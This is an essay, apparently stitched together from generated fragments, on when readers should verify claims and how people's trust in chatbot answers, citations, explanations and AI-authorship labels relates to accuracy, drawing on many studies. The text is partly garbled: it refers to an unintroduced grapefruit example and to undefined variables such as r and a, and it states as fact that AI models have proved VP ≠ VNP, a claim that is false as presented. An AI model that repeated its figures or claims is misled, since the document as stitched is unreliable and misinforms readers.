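Checking takes time, and nobody can check everything. Let *p* be the reader's confidence in a claim after reading it. If she means to act on it, she should check it first when

(1 − *p*) × loss if the claim is false > cost of checking

Suppose a Colombian lawyer asks a chatbot which article of which law supports an argument. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access and found that only about half of the provisions the models cited were correct. The others were the wrong provision or did not exist. If filing a wrong citation would cost the lawyer $500 and looking it up costs $5 of her time, filing without checking has an expected loss of about $250, so she should look it up. She could reasonably skip the check only if she were more than 99% sure the citation was correct.

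At 43% confidence, the woman may not need to check the grapefruit warning right away, because she can leave out grapefruit juice until she next sees her pharmacist. If the warning is false, she has only missed a few glasses of juice. Learning who wrote the page would raise her confidence to 69% or lower it to 27%, but she would probably skip the juice either way, so it isn't worth spending an afternoon finding out. If the page told her to stop taking the drug, she should call her pharmacist before stopping.

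A reader inclined to ignore a claim should reverse the probabilities in this rule and check when *p* × the loss from ignoring a true claim outweighs the effort of checking. The rule assumes that the check will settle the matter. If a check catches only some errors, she should multiply the expected loss by the share it catches. A second chatbot may catch only a small share, because it can miss errors it has in common with the first.

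### What it costs to doubt everything

In the model, a reader who believes nothing of uncertain origin sets *r* to zero for every such page, which makes every likelihood ratio 1. She then avoids being misled by these pages but also learns nothing from them.

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, simulated what happens when readers become more or less sceptical of news. In their basic case, 5% of the news came from unreliable sources, and readers accepted 60% of the reliable news and 30% of the misinformation. They scored the outcome as accepted reliable news minus accepted misinformation, each as a share of all news. They report that persuading readers to reject all misinformation improved this score about as much as persuading them to accept 61% of the reliable news instead of 60%.

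The averages suggest a slightly higher figure. Rejecting all misinformation gains 5% of 30 points, or 1.5, and each extra point of acceptance for reliable news gains 0.95, so the two break even at about 1.6 points. A campaign that ended all belief in misinformation would still do net harm if it led readers to reject two more in every hundred reliable stories.

This depends heavily on how rare misinformation is. The 5% figure comes from studies of online news in the United States and Europe, mostly from before ChatGPT, and it leaves out group chats and people's own posts. If half the pages on some subject were false, readers could reject 30 more of every hundred reliable pages and still break even.

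The score also makes the penalty for accepting a false story equal to the reward for accepting a true one. Acerbi and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that each false story could have a true one that counters it, so the two should carry equal weight. But the true story may never reach the person who believed the false one. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2023) points to recent cases in which misinformation has harmed people, including their health. Doubt therefore makes most sense where false claims are common or where acting on one would do serious harm, but it is probably a mistake as a general policy towards the web.

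### Where the model falls short

Readers seldom know *r*, but its exact value matters fairly little for sources of middling reliability. With *a* at 0.5, a reader who starts at 50% ends up at 70% if *r* is 0.4 and 80% if it is 0.6. Small differences in *r* matter much more for sources that seem excellent, because the likelihood ratio is 19 when *r* is 0.9 and 199 when it is 0.99. A reader of an unknown page almost never has grounds for telling those two values apart.

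She also can't easily learn *r* as she reads more reports. Merdes and colleagues simulated readers who received ten reports from one source and revised both their belief and their trust after each one. They ended up hardly more accurate than readers who never revised their trust. Because they didn't know how the source's earlier claims had turned out, they could judge it only by how well its reports fitted what they already believed. The same report can therefore lead a reader who thought its claim 90% likely to trust the source more, and leave a reader who thought it 5% likely with almost no trust in it.

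A single *r* also hides large differences between topics and kinds of question. Manrique and colleagues found that the models averaged 81% on multiple-choice questions about labour law but 71% on those about procedural law. The best model answered 90.5% of all the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above about 0.45 for correctness on written answers, where 1 meant full agreement with an expert's answer. A chatbot's good score on a quiz therefore doesn't justify using the same *r* for its legal memos.

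The most serious difficulty is that some sources want to deceive. The model assumes that an unreliable source ignores the truth, but a competent liar pays close attention to it. A website can earn trust by publishing a hundred accurate drug warnings and then use it to sell one worthless pill. Merdes and colleagues also tested a rival model that allows for sources that always lie. Its simulated readers, who began with moderate trust, still failed to recognise such a liar unless they had good information about how often claims of that kind were true. A long record of accurate warnings is good evidence for the next warning but much weaker evidence for the pill, so when judging the pill the reader should set *a* close to 1 and use a lower *r* than the warnings would justify.

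## How closely does trust in AI answers follow their accuracy?

When people know they are consulting a chatbot, researchers can compare their trust with the chatbot's accuracy. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A reader who is 90% sure of every answer is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Lowering her confidence to 70% would fix her calibration, but she still couldn't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, an ability called discrimination.

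Another reader is 90% sure of 60 of the answers, and 54 of those are right. She is 40% sure of the other 40, and 16 of those are right. She is calibrated too, but she can partly separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this skill is the AUC, the same quantity as the AUROC for detectors. Here it is the probability that a reader is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

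| Reader's confidence | Average confidence minus accuracy | AUC | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in all 100 answers | +20 points | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% in all 100 answers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% in 60 answers, 40% in the other 40 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 99% in the same 60, 80% in the other 40 | +21 points | 0.79 | 0.22 |

The reader in the last row sorts the answers as well as the one above her, but she is so overconfident that she scores slightly worse than someone who gives every answer 70%.

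Discrimination also reduces the number of answers a reader has to check. The reader in the third row can find 24 of the 30 mistakes by checking only the 40 answers she doubts. Someone equally sure of every answer would have to check about 80 to find as many.

### How uneven the answers are

A single accuracy figure for a chatbot would mislead its users, because the best systems are now extremely good at some tasks and unreliable at others. For example, AI models have proved VP ≠ VNP, but even leading chatbots often guess when they lack a fact.

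The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, with scoring that penalises a wrong guess more than an admission of ignorance. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 51% of the questions it could not answer correctly, down from 92% for its predecessor. On the firm's leaderboard from around the same time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, at 67%, while the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest guessing rate, at 1%.

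The firm's name for the rate of guessing is the hallucination rate, but this is not the share of a model's answers that are wrong. If a model can answer a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses wrongly on a fraction *g* of the rest, the share of wrong answers among those it gives is

(1 − *k*)*g* / (*k* + (1 − *k*)*g*)

Suppose two models can each correctly answer the same 60% of questions. The first has a *g* of 51%, so 25% of the answers it gives are wrong. Fewer than 1% of the second model's answers are wrong, because its *g* is 1%. Users can largely believe the second model because it usually declines the questions it would get wrong.

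These rates also depend heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. The company changed this to 2% the same afternoon, saying it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate. Neither figure contradicts the 51%, which covers only hard questions that the model failed, but customers who each saw only one of the three figures would form very different ideas of the product.

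Models could avoid most wrong answers by declining whenever they were unsure, but they would also withhold many correct ones, because their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed earlier studies of factual questions and found AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model with an AUC of 0.71 that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even at an AUC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28%. They argue that companies are often unwilling to lose that many correct answers, so the companies' models keep guessing. Their argument mainly concerns models that answer from memory. A model that searches the web can find facts it lacks, though it still needs a signal for when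 to search.

Answers about the news have problems of a different kind. In the latest joint audit by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) gives these results:

- 45% of answers had at least one significant issue
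- 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions
- 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information

We therefore can't infer that 45% of the answers were false. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. Sourcing errors still matter for trust, since a reader who trusts the BBC extends some of that trust to a claim attributed to it. According to the toolkit that BBC/EBU researchers published alongside the audit, the assessments took place in June and July 2025, so newer versions have since replaced the assistants they tested.

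More recent checks suggest that missing context is now a bigger problem than plain factual errors. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that get facts right but subtly legitimise conspiracy theories through poor judgement. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old figures as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers to the same question. A correct answer is therefore limited evidence that the next one will be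 correct, even when the question is identical.

### How much people trust the answers

Most people who use chatbots for information trust what they get. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports a Reuters Institute survey of nine countries in which trust was 75% among people who had asked AI factual questions and 72% among those who had used it for news. As reasons for using AI, 64% cited faster and easier answers, while only 21% said its information was more reliable than other sources'.

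The public as a whole is much warier. According to Press Gazette, the same institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that a fifth of people globally trust chatbots' answers, but only 6% do in Britain. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* cites a figure of 44% among active users from that report. This is well below the 72% in Simon's survey, so the result depends on whom researchers ask and how.

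We can't tell from these figures whether people trust chatbots too much. To find out, researchers need to know how confident people are in particular answers and which of those answers are right. The 75% figure is the share of users who trust the answers, not how confident those users are, and their trust would be justified if the answers were nearly always right.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to each read a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions, usually with an explanation, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which is the probability it internally assigned to each answer. Participants could not see this probability.

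The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. They were also badly overconfident on the exam questions. The models' internal confidence could therefore have helped identify many wrong answers, but readers got little of that information from the text.

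Most participants did not know the subjects well enough to make up for this. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Being more suspicious would not have helped them much, because they were not good at telling which answers were wrong.

The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all long out of date. Steyvers and colleagues also chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A user who was equally confident in a current model would probably be less overconfident because the model is right more often, even if she were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

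### Length and wording

A feature of an answer can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it tends to differ between them, which in the reliability model means that its likelihood ratio is not 1. Length doesn't help, because a model can write three paragraphs in support of a right answer or a wrong one.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the nine-word ones.

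Those AUCs are low partly because the researchers assigned the expressions of doubt without regard to the model's actual confidence. People still trusted an answer much less when it began with "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. This result comes from a subset of existing ratings, not a new trial, but it indicates that readers can use expressions of doubt that reflect the model's confidence.

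Yona and colleagues want developers to train models to write "I am confident" when they would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" when they might well give a different one. A general notice that chatbots make mistakes cannot replace this, because it applies equally to every answer and so can only lower trust in all of them.

Even if a model's hedges faithfully reflected how much its answers vary, they would not warn readers about errors it repeats every time. GPT-4.1 was often wrong on hard science questions even when at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed. Yona and colleagues accept that such errors would remain unless the model's knowledge improved.

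### Citations

Many chatbots now add links to their answers, which give readers something to check but also a reason to feel that checking is unnecessary. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Of those who saw citations, some got web pages that a search had found for the answer, and others got pages from earlier participants' questions, which were normally unrelated to the answer.

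Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one. The effect was small, since the number of citations accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust on average, though by less than relevant ones, so some participants must have noticed that something was wrong.

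Participants could see a citation's web address by holding the mouse over its number, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. They gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had inspected. When those citations were random, the answers averaged 7.55, no better than the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

People who checked an answer trusted it less, but this doesn't show that checking lowers trust, because Ding and colleagues did not randomly assign who would check. They suggest that people who already doubted an answer may have been more inclined to check it. The experiment also did not record which answers were correct, so it measures changes in trust but not whether people trusted correct answers more than incorrect ones.

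People report better habits in surveys. Press Gazette reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the sources. The Decoder gives a figure of 4% for regular clicking, probably as a share of everyone surveyed, since 10% use chatbots for news and 42% of that 10% is about 4%. The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) found that a third of people say they consistently click through from the AI answers that search engines display, while 28% say they rarely or never do.

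A citation is more useful when software has already compared it with the answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested this with 26 creative professionals, who used an AI assistant to develop stories about climate change. One version of the assistant gave quotations ordinary numbered citations. The other also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red to show how closely it matched the source document.

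Participants hovered over citations about 21 times with the colours and 3.5 times without them. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the underlines were new things to hover over and accounted for 95% of the hovers. The average number of source documents people opened rose only from 1.8 to 2.6, which could be chance.

The better evidence is that people inspected each red underline about 3.2 times and each green one 0.9 times. Of the 84 quotations underlined in yellow or red, 79 were wrong, mostly because the model had invented them or attributed them to the wrong source. Trust in the tool also rose, from 4.6 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. So a feature can raise trust overall and still direct people's doubt to the quotations most likely to be wrong. However, the colours show only whether a quotation matches its source, so a false statement quoted accurately would be green.

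### Passages and explanations

Instead of a link, a chatbot can show the relevant passage or explain why its answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the three approaches in a study of 162 people, each of whom judged 15 statements that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the statements were plausible errors that the researchers had prompted a model to produce. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the statement, and the third read an explanation from a model prompted to justify the statement.

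All three groups judged between 81% and 86% of the statements correctly, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. But people who read explanations accepted 86.5% of the statements, compared with 71.5% for those with the full article and 64.7% for those with passages. One can use these averages to estimate how many right and wrong statements each group accepted.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who had nothing to check an answer against. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. They paid participants for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong. Each of five groups of 25 saw either the answer alone or the answer with one of four kinds of supporting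 text.

| Study | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues (approximate) | Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 points |
| | Three passages | 84% | 19% | 65 points |
| | Explanation by a model | 98% | 60% | 38 points |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| | Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
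| | Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| | The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

The difference in the last column measures discrimination. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people with passages discriminated as well as people with the whole article, but they were more cautious and took 33 seconds per judgement instead of 46. People with explanations took 25 seconds but missed more than half of the errors. This barely lowered their overall score, because most of the statements were right and accepting nearly all of them worked fairly well. If half the statements had been wrong, the same acceptance rates would have given them a score of about 69%, compared with about 82% for the other two groups.

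The explanations may have done more harm than usual in this experiment. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but the researchers had told that AI to defend the answer. It still sometimes pointed out an error. A model told to look for mistakes would probably be more useful.

The figures from Palod and colleagues don't support their conclusion that arguments for and against are the only kind of explanation that truly helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap between how often people accepted right answers and wrong ones was just as large when they saw the model's full reasoning. The summary also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which Palod and colleagues call false trust, was 47% with no explanation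 and between 41% and 44% with each kind of explanation. Each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so even the larger gaps in the table could be due to chance.

The two best formats seemed to work differently. The full reasoning led people to accept more right answers without changing how many wrong ones they accepted, while the arguments on both sides also led them to reject more wrong ones. If arguments on both sides really do help people reject wrong answers, that would matter most where acting on a wrong answer does serious harm.

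People judged answers less accurately on problems where they found the model's full reasoning helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% of them correctly. Where they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Bad reasoning may have alerted them to errors, since most of the answers that came with unhelpful reasoning were wrong.

If the woman with the new prescription asks a chatbot about grapefruit, she should therefore ask it for the relevant passage from the drug's leaflet and check that the passage is in the leaflet. An explanation of why the answer is right would probably be more reassuring but less helpful. A passage is likely to be enough for a single fact like this. In the study by Irons and colleagues, the kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy on simple facts, but people with the full article did best on lists and summaries.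 If the chatbot has summarised everything the leaflet says about interactions, she would do better to read that part of the leaflet herself, because a few passages cannot show her what the summary left out.

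## Do labels saying that AI wrote a text help readers judge it?

Labels tell readers of articles and posts that a machine wrote the text, which chatbot users already know. Several governments and platforms now require labels, partly in the hope that people will read labelled text more carefully. But a reader who learns that a machine wrote a drug warning still has to decide whether to believe it.

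A label might change how much readers trust the writer, how strongly they believe the claim, or how well they tell true claims from false ones. Only the last is sure to make their beliefs more accurate. Suppose readers are 70% confident in every true post on a site and 40% confident in every false one. The table shows their average squared error, where lower is better, under three hypothetical labels.

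| | Confidence in true posts | Confidence in false posts | Error if half the posts are true | Error if 80% are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 70% | 40% | 0.125 | 0.104 |
| Label lowers belief in all posts | 60% | 30% | 0.125 | 0.146 |
| Label lowers belief in false posts only | 70% | 30% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Label brings the two closer together | 60% | 50% | 0.205 | 0.178 |

In this example, a label that makes readers equally doubtful of every post helps only if most of the posts are false. Some experiments have found results like those in the second and fourth rows, and others have found no effect.

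### Trust in the writer

People who admit to using AI tend to lose others' trust, as Schilke and Reimann found in 2025 in 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) explains that trust fell because people saw the use of AI as less legitimate, and that it fell whether or not they had already suspected AI use. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) notes that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

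A label saying that AI helped write a text can lower readers' trust even when the label is false. In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues showed people real Airbnb profiles, all written by human hosts. Readers trusted a host less when a label said the host had used an AI writing assistant.

Writers who don't disclose that they used AI seem to lose no trust. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026), two models rewrote six LinkedIn posts from before 2020, and 214 people rated a mix of unlabelled originals and rewrites. Rewriting had no detectable overall effect on how trustworthy the posts seemed. When participants later judged whether AI had altered each post, they were right 49% of the time, and they usually assumed a human writer when unsure. The instructions that raised trust most also told the model to add a new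 idea, so readers gave extra trust to posts containing a claim that the supposed author had neither made nor checked.

These results give writers a reason not to disclose that they used AI. If two pharmacists use a model to tidy up their articles and only one says so, readers will probably trust that one less, although the articles are equally accurate. Where disclosure is voluntary, a label may be better evidence of the writer's honesty than of the text's quality. The incentive to stay silent may help explain why the newspaper articles Russell and colleagues checked so seldom acknowledged the use of AI.

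Some loss of trust may still be reasonable. If a reader took a condolence letter as a sign of the writer's effort, learning that a model wrote it is relevant, but learning the same about a train timetable should hardly matter.

### Belief in the claim

Altay and Gilardi reported in 2024 that people were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. They traced this scepticism to people assuming that AI had done all the work. A short label can therefore mislead readers about an article that a journalist researched and a model only edited.

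Labels have less effect on some other kinds of text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each person then read an argument that GPT-4o had written for the policy. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author.

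The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. If the label weakened the arguments at all, it probably reduced their effect by less than a fifth. Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant differences in how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. Nearly everyone in the AI-label group believed the label, so disbelief cannot explain the result. Older participants were the exception, as their support rose about three points less with the AI label than with the human label.

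This result may differ from those of the headline experiments because readers can judge an argument by its reasons but have little except the source to judge a headline by. The label also described the model as an expert, which most labels don't do, and a plainer one might have put readers off more.

The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the arguments, so the experiment could not show whether a label protects readers from falsehoods. Li and Yang, whose work Joos and colleagues describe, tested this more directly by putting AI labels on both AI-generated misinformation and human-written content. They found no significant effect on perceived accuracy or credibility.

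The International Panel on the Information Environment combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, the panel found that labels modestly lowered the credibility of content on average, but the effect varied widely with the medium, design and setting. The panel advised against relying on labels alone. Corrections that people saw before the misinformation worked more consistently, with small to moderate effects in studies since 2020.

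The panel was about AI-generated misinformation, where lower credibility is an improvement. The same drop would make readers' judgment worse if the labeled article were accurate, so an average drop in credibility can't show whether labels help readers who see both accurate articles and misinformation.

### Telling true from false

To test whether AI labels help readers judge a text, researchers have to put the same label on true and false texts. An experiment published in the *Journal of Science Communication* in 2026 did this with 433 people in China, who each rated eight social media posts about food safety or disease prevention. GPT-4 wrote all the posts from articles on an official site that debunks rumours. Four posts gave the correct explanation, and four presented the rumour as fact. Some posts, chosen at random for each reader, carried a red notice that read "Attention: The content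 was detected as being generated by AI".

The notice lowered the credibility of true posts and raised that of false ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. On a five-point scale, true posts scored 0.21 points lower with the notice than without it. The paper gives a coefficient of −0.922 for false posts, which seems to measure the difference between the notice's effects on true and false posts. If so, false posts gained about 0.71 points, and the notice shrank the gap between true and false posts by about 0.92.

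People probably still found the true posts more credible than the false ones, but the notice appears to have removed much of the gap. The initial gap was at least a point, because the researchers had kept only true posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5.

The paper's explanation is that readers associate machines with objectivity, which helps false posts that look factual, and with coldness, which hurts true posts that depend on a good explanation. A simpler explanation could be that the label made people less sure of their own judgement. Unsure people tend to choose ratings near the middle of a scale, which would lower high ratings and raise low ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, the harm would depend on how well readers judged posts without the label, and a label might reduce belief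 in a false post that most people would otherwise believe.

The label lowered ratings of true posts more among participants with more negative views of AI. On the food-safety posts, it still raised these participants' ratings of false posts, but by less than it did for others.

The same reversal may not happen everywhere. The experiment used only eight posts, with one rating question for each, and removed the usual usernames, likes and comments. The red notice was also more conspicuous than most real labels. The researchers collected the data in spring 2024, and they suggest that Chinese readers' generally favourable attitudes to AI may have contributed. As far as they know, nobody had reported such a pattern before. Still, the result shows that a label can make people worse at judging posts, which researchers would miss if they tested only false posts.

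### What readers infer from a missing label

Labelling some texts can also change how readers see the others. When a site marks some stories as false, readers may assume that someone checked the rest and found nothing wrong. This is called the implied truth effect. AI labels could have a similar effect if readers assume that a person wrote any unlabelled page and that human writing is reliable.

LeeYouk describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues on claims shown with pictures. Labelling AI-generated pictures made people less likely to believe the false claims beside them, as intended. But it also made people more receptive to false claims with unlabelled, human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled ones. People were using the pictures' origin to judge the claims instead of checking the claims themselves.

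Neither step of the inference is safe. An audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded content with standard markers of AI origin to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and only 61% of it received a label. Suppose a platform did as well with text, never labelled human work by mistake, and had the same share of AI text, 24%, that Visokay and colleagues estimated for the web. The probability that a model was involved in an unlabelled page would then be

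(0.24 × 0.39) / (0.24 × 0.39 + 0.76) ≈ 11%

So a missing label should reduce a reader's suspicion that a machine was involved by only about half. Even if she knew that a person had written the page, that person might have a motive to mislead her, such as selling supplements.

### Suspicion where people and machines mix

Most pages carry no label, so readers decide for themselves which ones to suspect. Jakesch and colleagues found in 2019 that seeming machine-written lowers trust in a text mainly when readers believe that machines wrote some of the texts and humans wrote others. They called this the replicant effect. Readers who expect a mix have a reason to guess which texts are artificial, and they trust those texts less even if people wrote all of them.

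Readers who guess no better than chance whether AI wrote a text will suspect human and machine writing equally often. On a site where a quarter of the pages are machine-written, people will have written about three quarters of the pages these readers suspect. Russell and colleagues showed that practised readers do better, but most people have no way of knowing whether they are among those readers.

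Knowing that AI use is common does not always make people suspicious. In experiments on written messages, recipients formed overly favourable impressions of senders even when researchers told them that the senders might have used AI. This happened even though 46% of participants said they had used such tools for messages in the previous two weeks.

Readers also voice suspicion of AI writing outside the laboratory, in book reviews. For a study published in September 2026, Dibia collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers. A language model identified 38 of the reviews, or 4.4%, as accusing a book of being AI-written. The share was 35% for books about generative AI, although all of those accusations were about three titles. It was below 6% in each of the other seven categories, of which gardening had the highest share.

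At least two of the accusations were certainly wrong, because they targeted books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Seven of the 36 accusations that could be classified offered no evidence, and others cited bland prose or a lack of depth. Six were about exam-preparation guides for computer security, which follow a published syllabus and would be formulaic whoever wrote them. Dibia concludes that "AI-generated" is becoming a general complaint about generic writing.

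Other reviewers had better grounds for their accusations. One wrote that the author of a guide to herbs did not exist and that some photographs showed the wrong plants. Readers can check both claims, and wrong photographs in a herb guide are dangerous whether a person or an AI chose them. Eight books drew accusations from at least two reviewers, and for four of them, reviewers pointed to concrete signs such as an untraceable author or machine-made pictures. Such agreement is stronger evidence than a single complaint about style, although the reviewers may have read one another's comments.

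Dibia did not establish which books were AI-written, so the study can't show how often the accusations were wrong. Readers may accuse books about AI more often because the subject makes them think of AI writing, or because more of those books are AI-written. Self-published books attracted more suspicion than those from established publishers, which gives some support to the second explanation.

Suspicion of AI authorship had no visible effect on sales rank. The book accused most often, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, kept an average of 4.1 stars even though half of its collected critical reviews cited AI authorship. Buyers would have missed the complaint if they looked only at the average, and might have overestimated how many readers shared it if they read only the complaints.

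### When readers prefer the machine's version

The reviewers who use "AI-generated" to mean badly written may not share most readers' tastes. In the experiments behind *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg had adults read a short story by a person or by ChatGPT. They told half the readers that the author was human and half that it was ChatGPT, whoever had written it. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) gives the results for the published version, which had 1,682 participants. Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Ratings were about 3% higher when readers believed the author was human.

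The highest ratings therefore went to machine-written stories falsely labeled as human. About 900 other people tried to guess who had written the stories, and were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in the other. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) mentions only the lower figure, which makes readers seem to do worse than chance. The preprint's summary covers both tests and describes readers as doing no better than chance.

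Every reader in the rating experiment was told that either a human or an AI had written the story, so the results cannot show whether the AI label lowered ratings or the human label raised them. *Know Your Author* (2026) included a group that saw no label. Average ratings were 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. If the AI label alone caused the penalty, the unlabelled stories should have scored about as well as those with a human label. However, this second study had only about 250 readers and could easily have missed an effect of 3% or 4%.

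Much larger samples do show a penalty. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments conducted with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Readers enjoyed the same creative writing less if they believed AI was involved. Presenting the work as a human-AI collaboration did not reliably reduce the penalty.

Asking a chatbot for a second opinion would not avoid the bias. *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, 2025) reports an experiment in which 556 people and several language models judged which of two texts better captured a given style. Swapping the author labels changed both groups' judgements, and the models' preference for texts labelled as human was 2.5 times as strong as the people's.

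Stories aren't true or false, so a reader who values one less after learning that AI wrote it has not necessarily made a mistake. Someone may reasonably care whether a person wrote a story about grief. Discounting a drug warning because AI wrote it does more harm, since the reader needs to know whether the warning is correct.

### What a more useful label would say

An AI label can help readers judge a claim only if labelled and unlabelled texts differ in accuracy. Suppose again that human-written pages are right 80% of the time, machine-written pages 60%, and a quarter of all pages are machine-written. A perfectly reliable AI label should then lower a reader's confidence in a page's claim from 75% to 60%.

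An AI label can end up on the more trustworthy of two pages. Under some rules, a pharmacist who had a model write up her notes would have to label her page, while a site owner who reworded a chatbot's warnings would not.

An alternative is to warn readers that a post could mislead them. LeeYouk summarises research comparing such warnings with labels saying how a post was made. Both lowered belief in misleading posts, but the warnings, alone or combined with an AI label, were better at discouraging people from sharing them. However, someone has to identify the misleading posts first, which is much harder than recording that a writer used AI. The Chinese researchers suggest adding a notice that nobody has independently verified the information, but they have not tested it.

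Labels can also give more detail. LeeYouk cites an experiment with news disclosures that covered the use of AI, human oversight and accountability. Readers who saw them checked sources more often, but trusted the news less and were less willing to subscribe, even though participants said they preferred detailed disclosures. Publishers may well see these results as a failure, but the extra checking helps readers. Whether the lower trust also helps them depends on how accurate the articles were.

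LeeYouk also tested a detailed label for pictures that let creators state how and why they had used AI. Fifteen viewers each rated nine posts about the conflict between the US and Iran. In 26 of the 135 ratings, the viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust that the picture was authentic. That is sensible, because an honest account of how someone fabricated a picture is a good reason not to treat the picture as a record of events.

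The creators' disclosures were unreliable. Fifteen creators each filled in the form for three pictures, and one of them selected "audio cleanup" for all three. When the task supplied no source material, three creators still attached links to chatbot conversations from other tasks. The people who made these mistakes had no apparent reason to deceive anyone. Adding detail to a label gives readers more to check, but it also creates more chances for error.

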